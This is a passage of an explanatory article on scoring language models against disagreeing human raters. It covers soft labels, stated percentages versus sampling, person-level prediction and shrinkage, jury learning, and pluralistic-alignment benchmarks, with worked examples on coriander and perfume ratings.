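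One solution is to have the model predict a range for the share of people who would choose each answer. Gruber and colleagues describe labels of this kind, such as a curve over the possible shares for "toxic". One of their curves is centred on about 70% with a standard deviation of 13 points. A narrow curve around 50% would indicate a confident prediction that people are divided, while a wide curve would indicate that the model has no basis for predicting the share.

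Models' uncertainty is a weak predictor of human disagreement. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models that process both text and images. They calculated entropy, a measure of how evenly shares are spread, for the models' probabilities and for the raters' labels. The median correlation between the two was 0.24 for statements paired with sentences and 0.15 for statements paired with photographs.

### Getting a spread out of a model

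Language models normally give one answer, so researchers need a way to get a percentage for each option. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to each option as its next word, if the developer makes these available. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Or they can ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

Estimating a model's spread of answers by counting them requires many samples. If a model's true share for an answer is 70%, the typical error is about 14 percentage points with ten samples and about 8 with 30. Ruiz and colleagues ran each model five times, so the predicted shares for a post could only change in steps of 20 points. A shortcut is to have the model write 30 answers at once, as a string of digits such as "1124243", but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) warns that such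 short sequences are also imprecise.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these methods on a biased coin. The models' next-word probabilities were far from the coin's actual bias, while the percentages they stated and the sequences of 30 flips they wrote were much closer. Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between what a model can state and how it behaves.

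Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with six models on three sets of opinion questions. On a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means answers are evenly split, people's answers averaged 0.75. The models' probabilities were far too concentrated, averaging 0.32. Their stated percentages were slightly too flat, averaging 0.85. The two methods also often gave different top answers. For three of the models, this happened on 37% of World Values Survey questions.

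Liu and colleagues reconcile the two sets of shares by mixing them, with weights that mostly preserve the answer the model would actually give. The mixture's top answer matched the model's own 96% of the time, up from 72% for the percentages alone, but its distance from people's answers rose from 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixture is useful for studying a chatbot's own behaviour, but the stated percentages are better for estimating how people divide.

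Ni and colleagues compared percentages with repeated sampling in 120 settings, covering hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Percentages came closer to the raters' shares in 92.5% of settings, and in 98% when the comparison included only items that had clearly split the raters. Sampling was usually better at finding the majority's label.

However, the comparison is unfair to sampling. When sampling, Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label. Even a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split should give the majority's label every time, which produces a count of 100–0. Liu and colleagues created the same problem in some of their prompts by asking for the answer of "a typical respondent" from a country. A fairer prompt would describe a different randomly chosen person each time. Until someone tests that, asking for percentages is the best-supported method.

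### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on ChaosNLI and measured their probabilities before and after the reasoning. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' probabilities and the spread of the raters' answers fell in nearly every case, even when accuracy also fell.

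The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the MNLI pairs, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence, while the choice of model explained 83% of the variation in divergence. The reasoning mostly determined which answer the model ranked first, and the model's own tendencies determined how it distributed the remaining probability among the other answers.

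Ni and colleagues got a less favourable result. Reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons on the items that split raters. But ordinary models usually did better on these items when told to think step by step. The two studies are compatible if reasoning itself helps and training on single-answer problems hurts. In 40 cases that Ni and colleagues sampled, the reasoning models mostly treated the labelling guidelines as something everyone would apply in the same way, while the ordinary models took people's different backgrounds into account.

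### How close recent models come

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 2,000 GoEmotions comments, sampling 40 answers per comment from each model. It also tested RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, after training it on the dataset's human labels. The second column of figures shows the correlation between how divided the raters were and how varied the model's answers or probabilities were.

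| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on human labels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Disagreement among the raters explains only part of the gap. On comments where all the raters had chosen the same emotion, the language models often chose a different one, and their divergence was still between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. The language models matched the raters best on emotions that have obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and poorly on approval.

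Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, helped only a little. Going from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-5.4-mini's divergence from 0.575 to 0.554 but left its correlation with human disagreement at about 0.21. Inoshita and colleagues stress that this randomness isn't the same as disagreement between people. Using some of the human labels to correct the models' typical errors reduced divergence by up to 14%, but the models still did much worse than RoBERTa.

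The researchers conclude that closing the gap takes training on human labels, not a larger model. Their evidence that a larger model wouldn't close it is weak, because they tested only two small models and two of the cheaper commercial ones, and asking the models for percentages might have produced better spreads. Ni and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that size helped somewhat, though it helped more with predicting the majority's label. They also found that small models trained on thousands of human labels predicted the spread of emotion labels better than any of the large models. The large models did better than the small ones on a random sample of chatbot answers and on the most divisive hate speech.

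## Scoring a model against particular people and groups

A model may correctly predict that 40% of people dislike a perfume without being able to tell which people do. Person-level scoring tests whether it can. Predicting individual responses is easier if people fall into a few groups whose members respond alike, so researchers can start by looking for such groups in the ratings.

### Do the raters share one answer key?

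Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a method for this called cultural consensus analysis. It assumes that each question has one correct answer for everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person knows a fixed share *D* of the answers and guesses the rest. For yes-or-no questions, two people *i* and *j* then agree with probability

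*M* = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/2, so 2*M* − 1 = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ.

If Ann knows 80% of the answers and Ben knows 50%, they should agree on 70% of the questions, so *M* is 0.7 and 2*M* − 1 is 0.4. With three or more people, there are enough pairs to estimate how much each person knows.

The method also tests whether one answer key fits. Researchers use factor analysis to look for the patterns, or factors, behind a table of agreement. If all the agreement comes from one key, the first factor should explain several times as much variation as the second, and everyone should score positively on it.

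Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 general knowledge questions. The first factor was five times as large as the second, and the estimates of what each student knew correlated at 0.93 with their real scores. The method recovered every answer but one. It got that one wrong because most of the students wrongly thought that an actor called Burton had starred in *Spartacus*.

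They then analysed how people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. When people judged whether a disease is contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. When they judged whether it needs a hot or a cold remedy, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people scored negatively on the first factor. The other 12 might have been a group with its own shared beliefs, but they also failed the test when analysed separately, which suggests that people can disagree without forming neat groups.

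The test would have detected the problem in the earlier example, where Dawid and Skene's method treats four raters who can barely smell β-ionone as less reliable than the six who can smell it. Raters in the same group agree on all 100 products, and raters in different groups agree on 50, so 2*M* − 1 is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The two factors have sizes of 6 and 4, a clear sign that a single answer key doesn't fit the raters.

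But with 95 people in one group and five in the other, the first factor is 19 times as large as the second, and the data appear to pass. So a pass doesn't rule out a small group that perceives things differently. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a way to assess the fit without comparing the sizes of the first two factors. Romney and colleagues say that preferences need a different kind of model, since their method is for shared knowledge.

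### Grouping people by what they like

Food researchers often group consumers by their ratings. A common method starts with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces* reports the results for 120 people who rated five sauces. The table shows average liking for three of the sauces.

| Group | People | Boiled | Extruded | Oven-roasted |
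|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 7.02 | 4.57 | 6.49 |
| 2 | 31 | 3.39 | 5.90 | 5.61 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.73 | 7.28 | 6.75 |
| Everyone | 120 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 6.35 |

The oven-roasted sauce had the highest average liking of the five sauces, but it wasn't any group's favourite. Group 1 preferred the boiled sauce, group 3 preferred the extruded one, and in group 2 the extruded sauce tied for first place with a sauce not shown here. Giving each group its favourite would raise average liking from 6.35 to 6.82.

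That gain is probably too optimistic, because the groups and their favourites both come from the same ratings. Clustering divides people into groups even if their ratings are pure noise, and each group will seem to have its own favourite. Testing whether the groups' ratings differ doesn't solve this, since clustering forms groups whose ratings differ. A better check is to have everyone rate the sauces again and see whether each group still prefers its original favourite.

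Some groups are easier to accept as real because their members' preferences follow a simple pattern. In *Consumer heterogeneity in sweet-sour preferences*, as mixtures got sourer, 61 of 168 people liked them less and 46 liked them more. A model that predicted the average response to sourness would be wrong about both groups.

Which group a person belongs to can also depend on the clustering method. *AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data* compares two ways of clustering the same coffee drinkers. Both produced a group that liked roasted flavours and another that liked fruity or floral ones, but the two "roasted" groups overlapped by only about 25% and the two "fruity" groups by 34%. If both methods split people roughly in half, random assignment would give an overlap of a third or a half, depending on how overlap is calculated. The group descriptions would therefore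 be little use for deciding which coffee to offer a particular person.

### Why demographic labels may predict little

A shop may know a customer's age and gender but not which sauces they like, and preference groups often don't match demographic ones. *Resolving the Texture–Flavor Trade-Off in 'Annurca' Apples with an Integrated Postharvest System* found four groups of apple eaters, and neither age nor gender significantly predicted who belonged to which. *Consumer Acceptance of Dry Dog Food Variations* found six groups among 100 people, whose membership had little or no relation to income, age, gender or education. But in a survey of 901 people about flavoured water, *Consumer Expectation of Flavored Water Function, Sensory Quality, and Sugar Reduction* found two groups that differed in age, education, health and employment.

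A real difference between demographic groups may still be of little use for predicting individuals. Suppose women rate a perfume 55 on average and men rate it 45, with a standard deviation of 25 points within each group. With 1,000 people of each gender, this difference would be highly statistically significant. But predicting 50 for everyone gives a typical error of 25.5 points, and predicting the average for each person's gender only reduces it to 25. Similarly, about 58% of people in East Asia have two weak copies of the β-ionone gene, so assuming that any given person there has them would be wrong about 42% of the time.

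The ecological fallacy is expecting individuals to resemble their group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested its importance in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* by adding components for demographic groups to a model that predicts individual raters' toxicity labels. The additions didn't significantly improve the predictions.

The example also helps explain results that seem to conflict with this. *P1SCO* (2026) analyses more than 28,000 labels of social interactions on Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Gender, age, nationality, political ideology and personality significantly predicted the labels, and people from the same demographic group agreed with one another more than people in general did. But with that many labels, a factor can be statistically significant and still barely improve predictions about one person.

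### Demographics against a rater's own history

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared the two kinds of information. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3 8B on the text alone, on the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or on the text plus an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

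When the models predicted how raters in the training data would judge new texts, demographic information helped somewhat, but each rater's identifying number helped much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For raters who weren't in the training data, neither helped noticeably.

If the models had learned how groups such as older women tend to judge politeness, this should also have improved predictions for new raters. The researchers found that most of the improvement came from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so the combination identified them individually. All the raters were from the United States, so demographics might matter more in a comparison between countries.

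On the sarcasm dataset, the overall winner of the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition also benefited more from raters' earlier ratings than from their age and gender. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, report that the system's error stayed at 0.156 when they removed age and gender. It rose to 0.185 when they gave the system one example of each rater's earlier ratings instead of about 29. But another team, McMaster, found that demographic information improved its smaller model, with nationality and ethnicity helping most.

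### Person-level scores in the 2025 competition

The competition's person-level track used the same four datasets as its track for predicting spreads. For irony, where each answer is yes or no, the score was the error rate, which is the share of raters' answers that the system got wrong on each item, averaged over items. The sentence-pair dataset used a version of this that scores each possible label separately. For rating scales, the score was

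normalised absolute distance = average of |predicted rating − actual rating| / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating).

If a system predicts 5 on the sarcasm scale, which runs from 1 to 6, and the rater answers 3, the distance is the two-point error divided by the scale's range of 5, or 0.4. The same error on the scale from −5 to 5 gives a distance of only 0.2, because that scale's range is 10.

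The table includes the three best systems and two baselines that Leonardelli and colleagues provided. Lower is better.

| | Sarcasm (872 raters) | Irony (506 raters) | Same meaning (4 raters) | Sentence pairs (4 raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
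| Random label | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

The Opt-ICL system uses a language model with 12 billion parameters, trained on more than 40 datasets of varied answers and then on the competition's own data. To predict a rating, it takes a prompt containing as many of that rater's earlier ratings as will fit. It estimates how likely each answer is, and on rating scales it submits the median of that distribution, which minimises the expected distance from the rater's actual answer. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a simpler system, in which choosing past answers that covered the rater's different labels worked better than choosing them at random or by similarity to the new text. The twinhter team's smaller model did best on the two datasets with only four raters.

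On irony, Opt-ICL was the only system that significantly beat the baseline of always giving the most frequent label. It mispredicted 28.9% of answers, compared with 31.6% for the baseline. Comparing the systems only with random guessing, which is wrong half the time, would have made all of them look successful.

### The average is the score to beat

Even the most frequent label is a weak baseline, because it ignores the item. A system could beat it by learning which replies most people find ironic, without learning anything about individuals. To measure what personalisation adds, a researcher should compare the system with one that receives the same items but predicts the same label for everyone on each item.

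The closest available comparison is Sorensen and Choi's test with one example per rater. This version had an error rate of 30.5% on irony, so using longer rater histories reduced the error by only 1.6 percentage points. That may overstate the benefit, because Sorensen and Choi had trained the system to work with many examples.

Average ratings can be hard to beat as predictions of individual ratings. For the New Yorkers' ratings of odour intensity, predicting each odour's exact average for everyone would give a correlation of about 0.60. A "personal" model that reached 0.50 would do far better than chance but worse than predicting the average.

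Haddad, Medhanie and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, seem to have overlooked this distinction. They trained a device with 16 chemical sensors to predict how pleasant people find odours. For 22 essential oils, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the median ratings of 14 people. The researchers concluded that they could predict whether someone they had never tested would like an odour. But each person's own ratings correlated with the group's median at only 0.72 on average. If the device's predictions resemble a person's ratings only because both resemble the median, their correlation with that person's ratings would be about 0.64 × 0.72 = 0.46. Predicting the group's median for everyone would do much better, at about 0.72. (This figure is slightly too high for a new person, because each of the 14 contributed to the median.)

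### Blending a person's ratings with the average

The best approach is usually to combine the average with what is known about the person. In their winning entry for DREAM's individual task, Li and colleagues gave a person's own rating a weight of 0.2 and the group's average a weight of 0.8. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks the gap between a person's rating and the average.

Suppose people rate a scent 40 on average and Ann rates it 90. Part of the 50-point gap is probably noise, so her next rating is likely to be lower. If people's stable views and the noise both follow bell curves, the best weight for Ann's own ratings is

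weight = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance / number of ratings).

With the perfume company's standard deviations of 20 points for stable views and 15 for noise, the weight for one rating is 400/(400 + 225) = 0.64. The best prediction for Ann is 40 + 0.64 × 50 = 72. If she had rated the scent four times and averaged 90, the weight would be 0.88 and the prediction 84.

| Prediction for a person who has rated the scent once | Typical error against their stable view | Typical error against their next rating |
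|---|---|---|
| The group's average | 20 | 25 |
| Their own rating | 15 | 21 |
| The blend | 12 | 19 |

Blending the average rating with Ann's own rating works better than using either alone, because the average leaves out what is particular to Ann and her own rating includes noise from the one occasion when she gave it.

Li and colleagues' much lower weight of 0.2 would be right for a single rating if the noise had four times the variance of people's stable views. But the low weight doesn't show that smell ratings are that noisy. Their models had to predict ratings of new molecules from chemical structure, and a low weight would also work best if structure explains little about why people's ratings differ.

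They also compared the blend with the right baseline, the same kind of model trained on the group's averages alone (a weight of 0). This model did worse than the one with a weight of 0.2. Personal ratings therefore helped, although the paper only plots the comparison and its text doesn't give the size of the gain.

Using the same weight for everyone can distort the target for someone who consistently differs from the average. Suppose a person can't smell a molecule and rates its intensity 0, while the average rating is 60. The model's target for this person becomes 48, even if they would answer 0 every time. With repeat ratings, researchers could give more weight to a person's own ratings when those ratings are consistent.

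### New raters and raters with few ratings

The formula gives a weight of zero for a new customer with no ratings, so the shop should start with the average. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that asking for demographic details won't improve much on the average. Asking for a few ratings may help more. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which using even a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts produced significantly better predictions than a general model.

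It makes sense to ask about items people disagree about, because learning that a customer likes vanilla reveals little if nearly everyone does. The questions should also cover different kinds of disagreement, since a customer's response to violets, for example, doesn't help predict their response to musk.

The 2025 competition didn't test systems on new raters. To do so, researchers could keep some raters out of training entirely, then reveal none, one, five and twenty of their ratings and measure how the score improves. A shop could use the results to learn how many questions a customer has to answer before personal recommendations work better than recommendations based on average ratings.

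Algorithms don't always make better predictions for people who have given more ratings. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of text ratings. Within a dataset, the algorithms were not significantly worse at predicting people who had given fewer ratings. By contrast, Sorensen and Choi's system did clearly worse with one example per rater. The results may differ because Sorensen and Choi removed examples from the same raters, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different raters, who may have differed in other ways. Some of the 15 algorithms also only predict averages, and others may make poor use of personal data, in which case more of it wouldn't help.

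### Privacy and stereotypes

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who share fewer ratings for privacy reasons probably won't get much worse predictions, though they note that their evidence is only correlational. Withholding names doesn't fully protect raters. In the datasets Orlikowski and colleagues used, age, gender, race and education were enough to single out some of them. Smell ratings can reveal more personal information, since a weak response to β-ionone is a clue to which version of a gene someone carries.

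Using groups instead of individual histories avoids some of these problems but can lead to stereotyping. For example, a model told only that someone is Hadza might predict a neutral reaction to the smell of fish, but few of the Hadza in Kowal and colleagues' study reacted that way. Researchers can detect stereotyping by checking whether a model's predictions are nearly the same for everyone in a group. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that learning from individuals' ratings could preserve differences within groups that demographic descriptions hide.

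### Who gets the worst predictions?

An average score can hide the people a model serves badly. If a model is wrong about 10% of the answers from 90 raters and 60% of the answers from another 10, its overall error rate is only 15%. The competition's scores could hide this because they average over items and don't include each rater's error. A worst-group score avoids the problem because it is the highest error rate of any group.

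Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models tended to make worse predictions for people who disagreed more with other raters. On a scale from 0 to 100, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 250 to the average squared error. For a model that is typically off by 25 points, this would raise the typical error to about 30 points. They interpret this as a bias towards people with popular opinions, which is plausible, but careless raters also disagree with others, and no model can predict their mistakes. Having the same people rate the same items again would show how much of the extra error comes from noise and how much from stable views that the models fail to learn.

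Worst-group scores also need enough data. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 30% for each of 20 groups, and a researcher has 25 answers from each group. The worst group will typically appear to have an error rate of about 47% by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the groups in advance, report the uncertainty for each one, and check the worst result on new ratings.

### Choosing whose views count

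Sometimes a system must give one answer even though groups disagree, as when a website decides whether to remove a comment. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed that the person responsible should explicitly choose whose views count. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system fills the seats with matching raters and combines their predicted votes. When practitioners tried it, the juries they chose changed 14% of the classifications.

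Suppose 30% of group A and 70% of group B consider a comment toxic, and A makes up 80% of the population. Overall, 38% of people consider it toxic, so a majority vote would keep it online. On a jury with three members from A and nine from B, the expected share is 60%, so the comment would probably come down. If the comment is an insult aimed at group B, there is a good argument for giving B's members more seats.

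The main argument for jury learning is that a majority vote also determines whose views count, but implicitly, through whoever happened to label the data. When the jury is stated, other people can criticize it and check whether a different one would reach a different verdict. The method can also use individual raters' histories. Orlikowski and colleagues note that the full model from Gordon, Lam and colleagues, which included raters' identities, did substantially better than a version with only demographic information.

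But stating the choice of jury doesn't justify it. A company could try several juries and report the one that makes its model look best. Also, the jurors' votes are predictions, which may be least accurate for the dissenting raters the method is meant to include. If a dataset contains only three people from a small group, giving that group six seats repeats their views without making them more representative. And when the jury votes, jurors in the minority are still outvoted.

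An evaluator can reduce the risk of a self-serving choice by fixing the jury before seeing any model's score and by reporting results for several other reasonable juries. If the same model wins with all of them, the choice of jury matters little for that comparison. If the winner changes, the evaluator has to defend the choice on grounds such as who will use the system or who would be harmed by its mistakes, because the ratings alone don't determine which jury to use.

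## Judging open-ended answers when people disagree

A chatbot asked "Does fresh coriander taste good?" replies in a few sentences, which can't be scored by their distance from an average rating. Some free text can still be checked against one correct answer. In *Sniff AI*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 40 people sniff scents and describe them aloud, and tested whether an AI system could identify which of 20 labelled scents each description referred to. The coriander question has no correct answer to check against, and people differ partly because of their genes, so a researcher first has to decide how a good answer should deal with the disagreement.

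### One question, three good answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to serve people with differing views. To compare them, suppose that 70% of adults in some country like fresh coriander, 20% dislike it and 10% don't mind either way. (These shares are invented.)

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A model asked about the taste of cilantro might answer, "Many people enjoy its fresh, citrusy taste. Others dislike it, often because it tastes of soap to them, and some don't mind either way."

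Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective. For example, if a user has mentioned that coriander tastes of soap to them, the model might say that they probably won't enjoy it and suggest parsley instead.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer about as often as people do. Over 100 conversations, the model would say "Yes, it's delicious" about 70 times, "No, it's horrible" about 20 times and "I can take it or leave it" about 10 times.

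| Answer | Presents every view? | Suits a user who tastes soap? | Matches the population's shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overview, every time | Yes | No, it ignores what the user said | No, all 100 answers amount to "it depends" |
| The parsley answer, every time | No, it gives one view | Yes | No, all 100 answers are negative |
| The 70–20–10 mixture | No, each user gets one view | No, it usually calls coriander delicious | Yes |

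Together, the 100 mixed answers contain every view, and Sorensen and colleagues' definition lets a set of answers count as Overton-pluralistic. But each user sees only one answer, so the mixture would not help someone decide what to cook, though it would be useful for simulating a survey.

### How to score each kind

For an answer that presents several views, the obvious score is coverage, the share of people's views that it includes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, pair it with a second score:

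coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer.

If a model presents all three views of coriander from the survey and adds that some people taste chocolate, which nobody reported, its coverage is 3/3 and its validity is 3/4. Without the validity score, a model could do well by listing every opinion it can think of.

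For steering, Wu and Bodhwani measure whether the model gets closer to the people it is supposed to represent:

improvement = distance from the group's answers before steering − distance after steering.

Suppose 10% of people who find that coriander tastes soapy still like it. A model normally says that coriander tastes good in 70% of its answers, but this falls to 0% when the prompt mentions the soapy taste. The gap between the model and this group shrinks from 60 points to 10. Now suppose that 75% of people over 60 like coriander, but the model says it tastes good in only 40% of its answers when the user is over 60. The gap grows from 5 points to 35. A test that only checked whether the answers changed would count both cases as successes.

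Once researchers have sorted a model's free-text answers into categories, they can score the model against the share of a population in each category, using the same metrics as for soft labels. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes doing without fixed categories by mapping the range of human responses and checking which parts of that range the model's answers reach.

### How many views do chatbots cover?

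Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test of coverage called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, on topics from gun control to working from home. For each question, participants wrote their own view and rated how well eight models' answers represented it, from 1 to 5. They also voted on at least ten statements from other participants, indicating whether they agreed with each.

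The researchers used these votes to sort the roughly 60 people who answered each question into groups with similar opinions. A model covers a group's view if the group rates the model's answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The model's score is the share of groups it covers, averaged over the questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 questions on personal values |
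|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

No single model covered half the views, and the eight models' combined answers covered only 69%. DeepSeek V3 came first overall but last on politics, where o4-mini did best, so which model looks most pluralistic depends largely on the choice of questions.

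On gun control, seven of the eight models satisfied none of the six groups. The other, o4-mini, satisfied two groups, which together made up 66% of the participants. Its score for that question is 0.33 if every group counts equally and 0.66 if groups are weighted by size. With weighting by size, a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52 overall, higher than every model except DeepSeek V3.

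A neutral tone does not guarantee coverage, because a bland centrist answer can leave out most of what people think. On the political questions, models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that people in another study had judged more politically slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). But the comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance.

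### How well can models match a population?

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answer multiple-choice questions. They combined 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, opinion surveys, personality tests and ChaosNLI, with participants from more than 130 countries. Their score is

100 × (1 − model's distance from people's shares / distance of equal shares from people's shares),

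where distance is half the Manhattan distance. Equal shares for the three opinions of coriander are about 37 points from the true 70–20–10. A model that predicts 60–25–15 is 10 points away and scores 73, while one that predicts that everybody likes coriander is 30 points away and scores 18. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, since the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

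Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.5. Ten models scored below zero, which is worse than guessing equal shares. Larger models did better, but letting models reason for longer didn't help.

These scores measure how well the chatbots estimate people's opinions more than how they behave, because Hu and colleagues asked them for a percentage for each option. A chatbot could score 100 and still give every user the same opinion, such as that coriander is delicious.

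### Does preference training narrow the answers?

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sorensen and colleagues found that this training usually moved models' answers further from people's. On opinion questions, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and Americans' rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B.

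Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard mathematics behind one cause. With a common training method, the ideal result is

chance after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × reward),

where a larger β lets the model move further from the base model. Suppose the base model calls coriander good and bad equally often, and 60% of raters prefer "good". If a Bradley–Terry model supplies the rewards, the odds of "good" after training are 1.5 to the power β. The model then says "good" 60% of the time when β is 1, 84% when it is 4 and 98% when it is 10. A modest majority among the raters has become near-unanimity in the model.

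The finding holds for newer models that researchers can test in both versions. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used 59 economics questions from a US survey in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They had models answer many times as individual respondents, and separately asked them to estimate the percentages. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers. Lower is better, and assigning equal shares to every answer would score 0.582.

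| Model | Repeated answers, base | Repeated answers, trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Training made the repeated answers worse in all three cases, even at a high temperature, but made the stated percentages better or left them about the same. The trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size. Some of these problems may come from the prompts, which named a group but didn't describe a different person each time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most accurate stated percentages, at 0.267, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether training narrowed its answers, because the company hasn't released the base model.

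A model's range of answers can narrow even when there is no opinion to favour. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 pairs of models and reports that instruction training concentrated their choices when they had to pick one of 30 numbers.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) offer a more favourable interpretation in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to versions of Llama 2, five times each. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat version gave both sides far more often and repeated itself more. In the coriander example, training would replace a mixture of "delicious" and "horrible" with the same overview every time, so the model would do worse on the population test but improve its coverage. Hu and colleagues also found a mixed effect. Instruction training improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but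 worsened them on divisive ones. However, Llama 2 is an old model, and given the OvertonBench scores, we shouldn't assume that newer chatbots' overviews are complete.

Training can also make a model harder to steer. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the other side, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to which side. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. The experiment shows that a model's usual answer and its ability to give other answers need separate tests. Because the original training was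 deliberately one-sided, it doesn't show how much harder to steer commercial chatbots have become.

### Which objective, and whose views?

Calling a model "pluralistic" can therefore mean at least three things, and each also depends on whose views the researcher compares the model with. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both an objective and a group of real people, though they counted some of these more than once.

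| Objective | A whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting the reasonable views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting to a perspective | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Matching people's shares | 3 | 10 | 5 |

A model that succeeds in one cell may fail in another. For example, a country might have two regions with equal populations, where 80% of people in the north like coriander and 20% in the south do. A model that predicts 20% for the north and 80% for the south gets the national figure of 50% right but is off by 60 points in each region. Wu and Bodhwani use the same numbers to show that a national score can't support a claim about regions.

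None of the works that Wu and Bodhwani counted compared how well a model covers the views of different countries or subgroups (the two zeros in the first row). OvertonBench, which they count as a test against a whole population, drew all its participants from the United States. A model might cover every view Americans hold about coriander and still omit one that is common in Thailand.

### False balance

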